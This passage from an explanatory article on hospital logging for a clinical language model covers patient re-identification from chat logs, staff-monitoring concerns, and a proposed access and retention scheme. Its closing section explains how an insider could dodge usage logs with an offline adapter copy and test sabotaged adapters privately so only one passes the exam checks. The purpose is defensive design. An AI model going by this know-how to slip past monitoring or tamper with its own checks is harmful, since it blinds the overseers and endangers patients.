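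By the end of the conversation, 79.9% of the patients were among fewer than five people who matched the details given, and 64.6% were the only match. It typically took seven details to narrow the matches to fewer than five, or four when the rarest came first. Weatherhead and colleagues point out that running the model in-house doesn't remove the risk that someone who can read the logs will identify a patient.

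The exact percentages may not carry over to real hospitals, because the patients were artificial and a larger population would contain more people who match any description. Nobody has published a case of someone identifying a real patient from conversations with a clinical language model. But unlike a stranger, a hospital administrator who can read both the log and the patient database can search for the match, and may already know that the patient was on a certain ward last Tuesday.

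Logging also lets an employer monitor its staff. A junior doctor may hesitate to ask a basic question if a supervisor could read it or a lawyer could quote it in a malpractice case. Some doctors will use a chatbot on their own phones instead, which sends patient details to an outside company and leaves the hospital with no log. In Germany, many employers need the agreement of elected staff representatives before they introduce technology that can monitor employees.

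These are good reasons to limit logging, but they don't justify having no usage log. A hospital without one can't investigate a complaint, and it can't clear an innocent doctor either. It can reduce the harm by treating the text of conversations more strictly than the rest. Weatherhead and colleagues recommend access logging, encryption and retention policies. One possible arrangement is:

| Record | Who can read it | How long the hospital keeps it |
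|---|---|---|
| Text of questions and answers | A reviewer, after an alert or for a random check | 90 days, or longer during an investigation |
| User, time, model version, tools used and hash of the text | Security team | One year |
| Change log | Security team, auditors and engineers, none of whom can edit it | Several years after the hospital retires the model |
| Record of who read the logs | Privacy officer | One year |

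The reviewer should not be the employee's manager or the administrator of the model's server. The software can replace the employee's name with a code until the reviewer decides that an alert is serious and a second person approves revealing the name. The hospital should promise in writing that it won't use the log to judge how well or how quickly people work. Staff will probably believe this promise more readily if their representatives can see who has been reading the log.

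If the hospital deleted text after 90 days and an engineer's sabotage went unnoticed for four months, the earliest wrong answers would already be gone. The hospital would still know which doctors had used the altered version and could contact them, but it couldn't tell them exactly what they had read. The AI Act's six-month minimum could also apply to the text if the system is high-risk and the text is part of its automatically generated logs, so a hospital should take legal advice before choosing a shorter period.

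Encrypting the stored text prevents an administrator without the key from reading it. The administrator can still read requests while the server processes them, unless the hospital uses confidential-computing hardware.

### When someone runs a copy elsewhere

All these logs work only if people use the organization's own server. If an engineer copies the hospital's adapter to a laptop and adds it to a downloaded open-weight model, the hospital's usage log will not record anything they ask it. They could spend weeks trying to extract patients' names from the adapter without triggering an alert.

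The hospital might notice someone copying 140 GB of weights across its network, but an adapter of a few dozen megabytes is about the size of a slide presentation and would probably be easier to miss. Engineers also read these files for legitimate reasons, such as testing and backups, so a log entry showing that one of them opened the adapter is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

An insider can also use a private copy to prepare an attack. They could train dozens of altered adapters at home, test each against the medical exams the hospital uses, and install only the one that passes. The change log would show a single, apparently routine installation by someone whose job is to install adapters. The failed attempts, the clearest evidence of intent, would exist only on the insider's laptop.
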